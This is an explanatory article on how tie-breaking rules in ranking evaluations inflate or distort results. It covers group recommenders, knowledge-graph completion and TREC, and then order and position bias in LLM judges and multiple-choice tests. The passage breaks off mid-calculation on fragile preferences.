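### When ties barely change a ranking

Even frequent ties may have little effect on a long ranking. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) studied the questionnaires that homelessness services in St. Louis use to score how vulnerable each household is. Several households can receive the same score, so the researchers broke the ties at random ten times for each scoring tool, in groups of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, and compared the resulting rankings. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, stayed above 0.98 in every comparison.

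The ties in this check came from the official questionnaires. The study also had two language models rank the households, and their rankings were far less stable. Rankings from two runs of the same model had correlations between 0.03 and 0.48. Ties in the official scores were a minor concern for anyone deciding whether to use those models.

A correlation above 0.98 can still hide changes that matter to the people near a cutoff. Spearman's correlation depends on how far each household moves relative to the whole list, and breaking a tie moves a household only within its tie block. For *n* households in equal tie blocks of *m*, the expected correlation between two random tie-breakings is

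1 − (*m*² − 1)/(*n*² − 1).

With 325 households in 13 blocks of 25, this comes to about 0.994, even though every household is tied with 24 others.

In the study, 68 of the 325 single adults received intensive housing help. Caseworkers used their own judgment as well as the scores. If the 68 places had gone strictly by score, with the same blocks of 25, the first two blocks would have filled 50 places, leaving 18 for the 25 people in the third. The tie-breaking rule would have decided which seven missed out. Under an alphabetical rule, they would have been the seven whose names came last, and the correlation for the whole list would not have shown this.

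## Can a tie-breaking rule make a poor model look good?

A model that gives every option the same score has learned nothing, but it can still get a perfect test result if the test program lists the correct option first and leaves tied options in their original order. Several recent recommender systems owed much of their apparent success to a test of this kind.

### A test that listed the answer first

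A group recommender suggests one item, such as a film or a trip, to several people at once. Researchers often test these systems on two public datasets. CAMRa2011 holds film ratings from 290 households, and Mafengwo holds the travel records of 995 groups on a tourism website. In the usual test, researchers hide an item that a group chose, mix it with 100 items it did not choose, and have the model score all 101. Hit Rate at K, or HR@K, is the share of tests in which the hidden item ranks among the top K.

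Some papers published in 2024 reported very large gains. *AlignGroup* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported an NDCG@5 on CAMRa2011 that was 87.70% better than the best earlier result. NDCG@5 gives more credit the closer the hidden item is to first place. *Identify Then Recommend* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported an HR@5 of 0.9337 on Mafengwo for its method, ITR, even though ITR did not use the group labels that competing methods needed.

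In *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, Ma and Cheng (2026) retrained five recent methods from their published code and found that one detail of the training code and one of the testing code had together inflated many of the results.

The training detail was an extra formula. These models learn from pairs of items, one that the group chose and one that it did not. If the model gives them raw scores *s*⁺ and *s*⁻, the standard training objective, called BPR, is to minimise

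loss = −log σ(*s*⁺ − *s*⁻),

where σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows. The affected programs also applied the sigmoid to each score before taking the difference:

loss = −log σ(σ(*s*⁺) − σ(*s*⁻)).

They then ranked items by the squeezed scores. Although these programs used the finer 32-bit format, rounding could still create ties at the top, as it did in the low-precision search systems. For example, raw scores of 18 and 25 both become exactly 1.

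The testing program listed the hidden item first, followed by the 100 others, and sorted them with NumPy. NumPy's default sort does not guarantee that tied items stay in order, but here it tended to place the hidden item first among the items it tied with. A recommender in real use does not have this advantage, because nobody knows the right item in advance.

### Measuring hits when items tie

For a single test, HR@K is 1 if the hidden item's rank *r* is at most K, and 0 otherwise. The program averages this over all tests. When items tie, though, the scores do not determine *r*. Suppose that *a* items score higher than the hidden item, and that *b* items, including the hidden one, share its score. Its rank could then be anything from *a* + 1 to *a* + *b*. Ma and Cheng average over all these ranks, which gives the expected result of breaking ties at random:

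tie-aware HR@K = max(0, min(K, *a* + *b*) − *a*) / *b*.

The numerator is the number of places in the tie block that fall within the top K. If two items score higher than the hidden item and five others tie with it, the block covers ranks 3 to 8. Three of those six places are in the top five, so the tie-aware HR@5 is 0.5. A program that puts the hidden item first in its block ranks it third and records an HR@5 of 1.

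NDCG@K works in a similar way. With one hidden item, it gives a credit of 1/log₂(*r* + 1) if the item is in the top K and nothing otherwise, so first place earns 1 and third place earns 0.5. The tie-aware version averages the credit over the block:

tie-aware NDCG@K = (1/*b*) Σ 1/log₂(*r* + 1),

where the sum runs over the ranks in the block that are no greater than K. In the same example, ranks 3, 4 and 5 earn about 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Dividing their total by six gives 0.22, less than half of the 0.5 that the original program would record. If the hidden item is not in a tie, both formulas give the ordinary result.

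### How far the results fell

Ma and Cheng calculated the original and tie-aware results from the same predictions, so any difference between them comes from how ties were handled. They also retrained the affected models without the extra sigmoid. The table shows HR@1 for recommendations to groups on CAMRa2011, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Average number of items sharing the top score | Original HR@1 | Tie-aware HR@1 | Tie-aware HR@1 without the extra sigmoid |
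|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConsRec | 1.00 | 0.2228 | 0.2209 | 0.2209 (it had none here) |
| ITR | 5.31 | 0.6057 | 0.1420 | 0.2128 |
| AlignGroup | 8.58 | 0.7400 | 0.1094 | 0.2153 |
| DGGVAE | 18.17 | 0.9320 | 0.0611 | 0.2269 |
| DHMAE | 5,524.47 | 0.9782 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

DHMAE had the highest original result, 0.9782, and the lowest tie-aware result, 0.0002. These results are not comparable with the other rows because its program ranked the hidden film against all the candidate films, which is a much harder test than ranking it against a sample of 100. The two figures can still be compared with each other because they come from the same test. On average, more than 5,500 films shared the top score, and the chance of picking one particular film from that many is about 0.0002.

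ITR did nearly as badly on Mafengwo, where its HR@1 fell from 0.8144 to 0.0084 in the tie-aware test. On average, 82 of the 101 candidates shared the top score. ITR's HR@5 in the original test was 0.9384, close to the 0.9337 that Liu and colleagues had published, so the rerun reproduced their result. In the tie-aware test it was 0.0473, slightly below the 0.0495 expected from choosing five candidates at random.

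The inflation is usually smaller when K is larger. AlignGroup's HR@10 on CAMRa2011 fell only from 0.8324 to 0.7776, because a block of eight or nine items at the top fits within the first ten places in any order.

Ma and Cheng also compared each method's average fall with the logarithm of its average number of top-scoring items. Across both datasets, for recommendations to groups and to individuals, the correlations were 0.92 to 0.99, though each was based on only five methods. In a more direct test, they moved the hidden item within its tie block without changing the predictions. On CAMRa2011, AlignGroup's HR@1 was 0.7890 with the hidden item first in its block and 0.0028 with it last.

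### What remained of the progress

Without the extra sigmoid, the recent methods had no consistent lead over older ones. On CAMRa2011, DGGVAE had an HR@1 of 0.2269 for groups, against 0.2248 for CubeRec, which predates all five. On Mafengwo, CubeRec was ahead, by 0.6407 to 0.6333. AlignGroup's reported gain over ConsRec was 87.70%, but after the correction its NDCG@5 was about 3% lower than ConsRec's, at 0.4173 against 0.4305.

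Some newer methods kept an advantage in some tests. AlignGroup had the best HR@1 for individual users on Mafengwo, at 0.2717, compared with 0.2504 for the best older method. Ma and Cheng did not search for the best settings for each corrected model, so more tuning could change the order again. They limit their conclusion to this family of methods and do not claim that all progress in group recommendation is illusory.

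Ties did not explain every weak result. They had hidden ITR's failure, but its HR@1 for groups on Mafengwo fell further, to 0.0040, after the researchers removed the extra sigmoid, the main source of the ties.

The extra sigmoid also helped one model learn. When Ma and Cheng removed it from the Mafengwo version of ConsRec, the tie-aware HR@1 for groups dropped from 0.6152 to 0.4901. They suggest that squeezing the scores makes training less sensitive to large gaps between them. Dividing the gap between raw scores by 64 inside the standard loss helped similarly, giving an HR@1 of 0.6221 with almost no ties. A team can therefore keep the training benefit without ranking items by squeezed scores.

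### A score with only a few possible values

Extra sigmoids can cause ties, and so can simple scores with few possible values. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited such scores in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*. Each of their tests had one relevant item, listed first, and 30 others.

They begin with a score that gives all 31 items the same value. A stable sort leaves the relevant item first, so HR@10 is 1 and NDCG@10 is also 1. With random tie-breaking, the relevant item is equally likely to take any of the 31 places, and ten of them count as hits:

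expected HR@10 = 10/31 = 0.3226.

The expected NDCG@10 is 0.1466. These are the results of a score that carries no information.

The audit then used 30,000 tests built from Amazon reviews of beauty products. The score measured how well a product matched the user's past purchases on three yes-or-no attributes: fragrance-free, cruelty-free and sulfate-free. Three attributes allow only eight combinations, so a user's 31 candidates can have at most eight different scores, and some must tie. The relevant product tied with another candidate in 98.84% of tests.

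Guo and colleagues first broke ties by list order, then by a hash, which is a number computed from the user's and product's identifiers regardless of list order. The change cut NDCG@10 from 0.85 to 0.17 and HR@10 from 0.9997 to 0.3526. Both corrected figures are only slightly higher than they would be if every item had the same score. The choice of hash made little difference. The average NDCG@10 across 100 versions was 0.1694, and the exact average over all tie orders was 0.1693.

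Scores with few relevant ties hardly changed:

| Data and score | NDCG@10, ties broken by list order | NDCG@10, ties broken by hash |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, attribute match | 0.8474 | 0.1702 |
| Amazon, adjusted attribute score | 0.1689 | 0.1685 |
| MovieLens, tag match | 0.8380 | 0.2332 |
| MovieLens, film popularity | 0.5905 | 0.5905 |

The adjusted Amazon score subtracts what other information about the products and users already predicts, so its values are finely graded and tie in only 0.39% of tests. Breaking ties by list order made the plain attribute match look five times as good as the adjusted score, though the two were about equally weak. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the same rule made matching films by tags appear to beat simple popularity easily, but tag matching was far worse once the relevant film was no longer placed first in its ties.

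Guo and colleagues chose these scores, which were parts of a recommender, to isolate the effect. Their audit does not estimate how many published evaluations have the fault.

### The same error in other fields

Researchers had found almost the same fault several years earlier in work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). A model that completes these graphs might take "Paris, capital of" and score every entity in the graph as a possible ending. The test measures how high the correct ending ranks. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* that some evaluation programs put the correct ending first among equal scores. Under that rule, a model that gave every triple the same score would have earned a perfect result.

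Real models did this to a lesser degree. In one example, a model called ConvKB gave 8,520 of 14,541 wrong endings exactly the same score as the right one. ConvKB and a similar model, CapsE, use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turned about 87% of the relevant values in ConvKB and 92% in CapsE to zero, so the rest of the network received similar inputs for many different triples. In ConvE, an older model with almost no ties, the share was about 41%.

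Sun and colleagues placed the correct ending first, at random or last among the candidates, and measured mean reciprocal rank each time:

| Model | Correct ending first | Random place | Correct ending last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| ConvKB | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

Both newer models beat ConvE when the correct ending was placed first among tied endings, but lost to it when the correct ending was placed at random. A fourth model, KBAT, fell from a published score of 0.518 to 0.157, but its score was the same wherever Sun and colleagues put the correct ending. They traced the fall to test data that had leaked into its training.

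A search system's rating can depend on the names of the documents it retrieves. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, uses a program called trec_eval to measure how well systems rank documents. Before rating a system's results, the program sorts them again and breaks ties by document name. In *Tie-breaking Bias in IR*, Guillaume Cabanac of IRIT, the Toulouse computer science institute, gives an example with two users, Alice and Bob. Each has a system that returns an irrelevant document, a relevant one with the same score, and an irrelevant one with a lower score. Alice's relevant document is called WSJ5, and trec_eval moves it from second place to first. Bob's is called AP8 and stays second, so Alice's result is rated twice as good. Bob then changes his system, which happens to retrieve a relevant document called WSJ4 instead, and his rating improves only because of the name.

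Cabanac and his colleagues examined 22 TREC evaluations and found that results under this rule differed significantly from results under fairer ones. Ties were also common in TREC's later web search tests, from 2009 to 2014. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) reports that 77% of the submitted sets of results contained ties, and that on average 26% of documents were tied, in groups of about 12. Sorting by name also makes two search engines look more alike than they are, because it puts the documents that both leave tied into the same order.

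A rule that ignores relevance can still make results hard to repeat. The open-source search engine Lucene breaks ties by an internal number it assigns when it adds a document to its index. If it adds documents in parallel, the numbers can differ each time someone builds the index. For *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, Lin and Yang (2019) built five indexes of each of several collections and ran the same searches on them. The results usually differed in the fourth decimal place and sometimes in the third. The largest gap, 0.0058, was for tweets, which often tie because many have the same length.

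These differences are far smaller than those in the recommender tests, because Lucene's document numbers do not systematically favour relevant documents. But Lin and Yang point out that successive records on some leaderboards differ by similar amounts. They made the results repeatable by breaking ties with fixed document names (or, for tweets, dates), which made simple web searches about 20% slower.

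### Why the error keeps coming back

A remedy existed years before any of the affected recommenders. *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores* (McSherry and Najork, 2008) gives tie-aware versions of six standard measures, including NDCG. Listing every possible order of the tied items would take far too long, so these versions use formulas for the average score across all those orders. For most of the measures, the extra computing time was negligible. Eleven years later, Lin and Yang wrote that these techniques "have not gained traction".

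A tie-breaking rule can make a poor model look good partly because readers rarely see the rule. In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) reviewed the code behind published work on knowledge graphs and found four ways to rank a correct answer in a tie. Of the 27 works they list, eight gave it the best possible place, two gave it the worst, and three took the average of the two. The other 14 used whatever place the sort produced. The papers usually did not explain the choice, so two of them could report the same measure on the same data but have calculated it differently.

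Researchers also build on each other's code, often for a good reason. Liu and colleagues kept ConsRec's loss and item sampling method to make their comparison with it fair. Ma and Cheng found the extra sigmoid in several programs related to ConsRec, and in three older methods that ConsRec's authors had released with it for comparison. Reusing a test program makes results comparable only if its hidden rules affect every model equally, and a tie-breaking rule helps a model that produces many ties far more than one that rarely produces them.

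This also explains how such a rule can stay harmless for a long time. Listing the correct item first is convenient when building a test, and it makes no difference while scores are finely graded. The harm begins when someone changes the model, perhaps years later and in a different part of the program. This can happen without an obvious mistake by either the person who wrote the test or the person who added the sigmoid.

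*MLMLM* (2020), a later paper on completing knowledge graphs, adopted the random tie-breaking that Sun and colleagues had recommended. But researchers in one field do not always hear of warnings made in another, and the group recommenders of 2024, in a neighbouring field, had a very similar fault.

Perhaps the most important reason the error goes unnoticed is that it makes results look better. In Xu and colleagues' published results on CAMRa2011, AlignGroup had an HR@5 of 0.8193 and an NDCG@5 of 0.8180. These scores can be that close only if the hidden item almost always came first when it reached the top five. ConsRec's figures were 0.6407 and 0.4358. Xu and colleagues noticed that their gains were much larger on NDCG, and thought this was because their method captured finer details of group behaviour. Liu and colleagues noticed that ITR beat a rival called GroupIM on HR@5 but lost to it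 on HR@10, and suspected that GroupIM ordered its top items poorly. Both explanations were plausible, and neither required checking how the test program sorted equal scores. If the same error had halved their results, both groups would probably have searched the code for a mistake.

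## Does order decide an AI judge's verdict when two answers are close?

Order often decides the verdict when two answers are close. In tests with two answers of similar quality, swapping their order changed the verdict in about a quarter of cases for the most consistent judges and about three quarters for the least consistent. Swapping answers of clearly different quality changes far fewer verdicts. A judge's position bias therefore acts much like a tie-breaking rule, although its strength and even its direction vary between judges.

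### How a judge compares two answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an answer-comparison prompt that later studies reused. The prompt gives the judge a user's question and two answers, labeled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. The prompt also tells the judge to "avoid any position biases".

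An order swap tests whether the order of the answers affects the judge's verdict. The evaluator repeats the comparison with the answers swapped but the labels A and B left in place, so A always refers to the answer that comes first.

| Verdicts before and after the swap | What happened |
|---|---|
| A, then B (or B, then A) | The same answer won in both orders |
| C, then C | The judge called a tie in both orders |
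| A, then A | Whichever answer came first won |
| B, then B | Whichever answer came second won |
| C in one order, A or B in the other | The judge called a tie in one order only |

Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. Most studies also count ties in both orders as consistent. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes with the order.

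A judge can flip often without favouring either place overall. Suppose that it never calls a tie, that the first place wins both times in a share *f* of pairs, and that the second place wins both times in a share *s*. Then

share of verdicts for the first place − 1/2 = (*f* − *s*)/2.

If *f* and *s* are both 0.2, order decides 40% of the pairs, but the net lean is zero. If *f* is 0.2 and *s* is zero, order decides only 20% of the pairs, but the net lean is 0.1. The flip rate is the better guide to how much to trust a single verdict, while the net lean determines how much a chatbot gains if a script always puts its answer first.

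An AI judge's verdict can also change by chance when its tokens are sampled at random. To isolate the effect of order, an evaluator therefore also has to repeat the comparison in the same order.

### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots. To measure position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice, which gave them 80 pairs of very similar answers. They then asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders.

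| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining verdicts were in the wrong format. The test was deliberately hard, with answers that even people could not always tell apart. When the two answers were identical, the judges always called a tie.

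The judges' explanations did not reveal the problem. In one example, about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 preferred whichever answer came first and each time said that answer was more detailed. Telling the judges to avoid position bias also made little difference. With a shorter prompt that left out both that instruction and the request for an explanation, GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%, and Claude-v1's from 23.8% to 22.5%.

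Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers from different models. When they swapped the order of the answers, its verdict stayed the same in 67.5% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, a chatbot of similar quality, and in 98.8% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model not trained as a chatbot.

### More reversals as the gap narrows

In a larger study, *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in 15 judges on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 chatbots with those of one fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, the opponent was a human. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 4,800 verdicts per judge on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench.

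GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places in 82% of MT-Bench pairs, and Claude-3-Haiku did so in 57%. Chance explained little of the inconsistency. When a sample of comparisons was repeated three times in the same order, the best judges gave their most common verdict more than 95% of the time. Longer answers or prompts made little difference. Adding a third answer reduced consistency more, especially for weaker judges. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 76% to 68%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 70% to 34%.

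For every judge, consistency rose with the quality gap between the chatbot and its opponent. Shi and colleagues calculated the gap from the judge's own verdicts:

gap = | (wins + ½ × (ties + flips)) / pairs − ½ |.

Part of the link follows from this formula. If the judge is consistent in a share *c* of pairs, the remaining 1 − *c* are flips, and each counts as half a win. The highest possible win rate is *c* + (1 − *c*)/2, so the gap cannot exceed *c*/2. If the judge is consistent in 60% of a chatbot's pairs, that chatbot's gap cannot exceed 0.3, however good or bad its answers are.

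Better evidence comes from a test that controlled in advance how close the answers were. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this test, called SAGE, which has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote all six. A separate model's quality scores varied less among the hard answers, and people took 10.4 minutes to compare two of them, against 7.3 minutes for two easy ones.

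Each judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs in which the two verdicts conflicted:

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Conflicts were two to four times as common among the hard pairs, and the same held for most of the nine other judges in the test. Some of these conflicts have causes other than order. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. A tie in one order and a winner in the other also counts as a conflict. The human figures include ordinary disagreement as well, because different people judged the two orders.

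In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues found that verdicts changed with the order of the answers in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. All three are small models, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest judges.

### Have newer judges lost the lean?

Some judges now show almost no order bias on standard tests, but newer models do not always do better than older ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, each in both orders, and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half.

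| Judge | Released | Distance from one half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 |

The lean was larger in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o, and larger in Gemini 3.1 Pro than in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two cheaper models had the largest leans in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B at 0.192. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

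These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2023. Zheng and colleagues measured bias on pairs of answers from a single model, while these comparisons were between different chatbots and include many lopsided pairs. Because of those lopsided pairs, a lean of 0.004 across all pairs does not rule out a larger one among the close pairs.

Most judges were less consistent on harder questions. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. The rate fell by about two fifths for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agreed most often with the correct labels. A likely reason is that whether two answers are close depends partly on the judge. A judge that can't solve a mathematics problem may find two solutions equally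 plausible, while a better judge can tell which is right.

Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal a judge's lean toward one position, because a judge with a lean can make the same choice each time. Qwen 3 8B had the largest lean of the 21 judges, yet its test-retest reliability, a measure of agreement between repeated runs, was 0.992 out of a possible 1.

A judge that leans only slightly on one task may lean strongly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found a very strong one when the same model compared summaries. Order affected its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, in 273 of 329 affected pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had fewer affected pairs (142)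 and a weaker preference.

Claude Sonnet 4's results call for similar caution. Its lean on MT-Bench was 0.008, but *WARP* (2026) used it to compare generated answers, counted every flip as a tie, and recorded ties in 46% of comparisons. For DeepSeek v3.2, the share was between 63% and 71%. These figures may include genuine ties, so they are upper limits on how often order mattered.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI judges on 29 questions, with 50 trials per question. Answer A won most trials on 21 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, which would be unusual by chance (p = 0.024), and on 17 when GPT-4.1-mini was, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.458). Yagubyan reads the first result as a preference for the answer that comes first. But it is weak evidence of position bias, because the study also describes the order as random in each trial, and it is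 unclear whether A refers to the first position or to a particular answer. If it refers to a particular answer, A may simply have been better on most questions.

The position a model favours can change with the task. Shi and colleagues found that Claude-3.5-Sonnet had almost no overall preference for either position when judging MT-Bench, but clearly preferred the second on DevBench. GPT-4 was also nearly balanced on MT-Bench, but favoured the first position on DevBench.

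### Order effects without a rival answer

Scoring each answer separately stops the order of the answers from affecting the verdict, but the order of the judge's instructions can still affect it. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models that scored texts with a rubric, a list that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. Choosing a score from such a list resembles answering a multiple-choice question.

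The researchers put the five scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each position exactly twice. A judge influenced only by the text would choose each position 20% of the time, even if it gave far more 4s than 1s. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last, at 27.8% and 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each of the two close to 20% of the time.

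Again, telling the judges to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Changing the number of possible scores affected the bias more, but sometimes increased it. A finer scale can reduce ties, as the tests with averaged scores showed, but Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled when Xu and colleagues moved from a 5-point to a 9-point scale. Five of the six judges were least biased on a 3-point or 5-point scale.

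The order of the criteria can also affect scores. A judge may score a summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one response. When Xu and colleagues reordered the criteria, a criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions was 0.80 points on the 5-point scale, when Qwen3.5-9B judged summaries.

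These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers to each prompt twice, once with the scores listed in a fixed order and once by averaging over the ten orders. The top candidate differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall lean, the top candidate differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

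Ties probably account for some of these changes. With the scores in one fixed order, several of the four candidates can easily share the top whole-number score, and averaging breaks the tie, as it did for the judges that scored answers separately. Some of the candidates that lost first place may therefore only have been tied for it.

### The pull of a place and the pull of a letter

In most of these tests, the answer shown first is also labelled A, so a judge that favours it could be responding to the position or the label. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two by renaming the assistants in the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose only from 65.0% to 66.2%, which suggests that it favoured the position. Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2%. The share of pairs in which it favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, so much of its apparent preference for the first position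 was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

The same problem affects multiple-choice tests, which researchers use to measure what a model knows. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, gave four models 1,140 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and counted a flip if the model did not choose the same option every time.

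| Model | Accuracy | Questions with a flip | Unevenness between places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 |

The last column is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the model's accuracy across the four places the right option can appear. This can be low even when the flip rate is high. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions but hardly favoured any place overall. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama to reason before answering, the advantage of any one place almost disappeared, with the standard deviation dropping to 0.81. Individual answers did not become much steadier, and the flip rate stayed above 53%.

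A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much order affects it. When GPT-4.1 mini first answered without seeing the options and then matched its answer to one of them, its flip rate, a measure of order sensitivity, fell by 7.6 points, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Hanna and Feng rotated the options but appear to have left the letters in place, so their study can't show whether a model favours an option's position or its letter. Separating the two would require varying the letters independently, for example by labelling the first option C. Hanna and Feng cite earlier work by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, who removed the letters altogether. This reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy as well, which suggests that the letters contribute to the bias and also help the model to answer.

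An apparent preference for a letter can also come from the questions themselves. In one part of the study, the models scored each option without seeing the others, so order could not affect the scores. GPT-4.1 mini still did worse when the right option was D. The cause was options such as "all of the above", which make little sense alone. An option like this was the right answer in 41 questions, and in 37 of them it was D. Without these 41 questions, the model's accuracy on questions with D as the answer rose from 77.4% to 82.6%.

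Separate scoring also brought back ties, mostly because three of the four models nearly always gave scores in multiples of five. A tie-breaking rule determined whether the answer was right on 4.9% of MMLU questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.2% for Llama.

### Where the lean comes from

A language model processes the first answer differently from the second for at least two reasons. One is causal attention. Attention lets a model use information from other tokens when it processes each token, and causal attention limits it to earlier tokens. The model can therefore use the first answer when it processes the second, but not the reverse. The other reason is position encoding, which gives the model information about where each token is in the text. Swapping the answers changes which one the model can use when it processes the other, as well as the position of each answer's tokens.

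Experiments that alter these two parts confirm that order affects the verdict through them. Hanna and Feng describe Set-Based Prompting, which changes the attention and the position encoding so that the model treats every option alike. Swapping the options then cannot affect the result, and accuracy stays about the same. Shi and colleagues cite two further methods that remove position bias in similar ways. All three methods require access to the model's internals, which the companies behind most leading judges do not provide.

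These experiments show how a model can respond to order, but not why one model favours the first position and another the last. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the bias came from the training data or from left-to-right processing, and left the question to later work. Left-to-right processing cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B both work that way and lean in opposite directions. The prompt also affects the bias. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in 50.0% of pairs and the second in 1.2%. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples, the same model favoured the first in 16.2% and the second in 28.7%.

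Training data could plausibly explain the direction of the bias, but this is still conjecture. RewardBench, for example, stores the better answer first in every pair, just as the faulty recommender tests listed the right item first. A judge trained on unshuffled data in that format could learn that the first answer usually wins.

Feng and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call situational preference. They argue that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair, conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%. Shifting criteria may therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained with a fixed rubric.

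## Does order only break ties, or does it overturn real preferences?

When the order of the options decides a comparison, it may only have broken a tie, or it may have overridden the model's slight preference for one option. Tests on résumés and paint colours have found signs of both. In some recent hiring tests, order even outweighed a missing job qualification.

### Robust and fragile preferences

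Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, try to separate tie-breaking from overturned preferences by changing the temperature. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, so an answer with a probability of 51% looks the same as one with a probability of 99%. Repeating the question many times at a temperature of 1 reveals the difference, because the model then samples answers according to their probabilities.

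The test shows the model options *a* and *b* in both orders, equally often, and counts how many of the choices go to *a*.

| Type of preference | Share for *a* at temperature 0 | Share for *a* at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for *a* | about 100% | above 50% |
| Fragile preference for *a* | about 50% | above 50% |
| Indifference | about 50% | 50% |

A 50% share at temperature 0 usually means the model picked the same position in both orders, so each option won once. A fragile preference looks the same as no preference at this setting.

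Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that values *a* at 5 and *b* at 5.1, and adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, *a* wins when it comes first, by 5.2 to 5.1, and *b* wins when it comes first, by 5.3 to 5. To imitate a temperature of 1, they add random noise to the value of the first option, equally likely to be anything from −0.4 to 0.4. If *a* comes first, it wins whenever the noise is above −0.1:

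P(*a* wins when first) = (0.4 + 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.625.

If *b* comes first, it wins whenever the noise is above −0.3:

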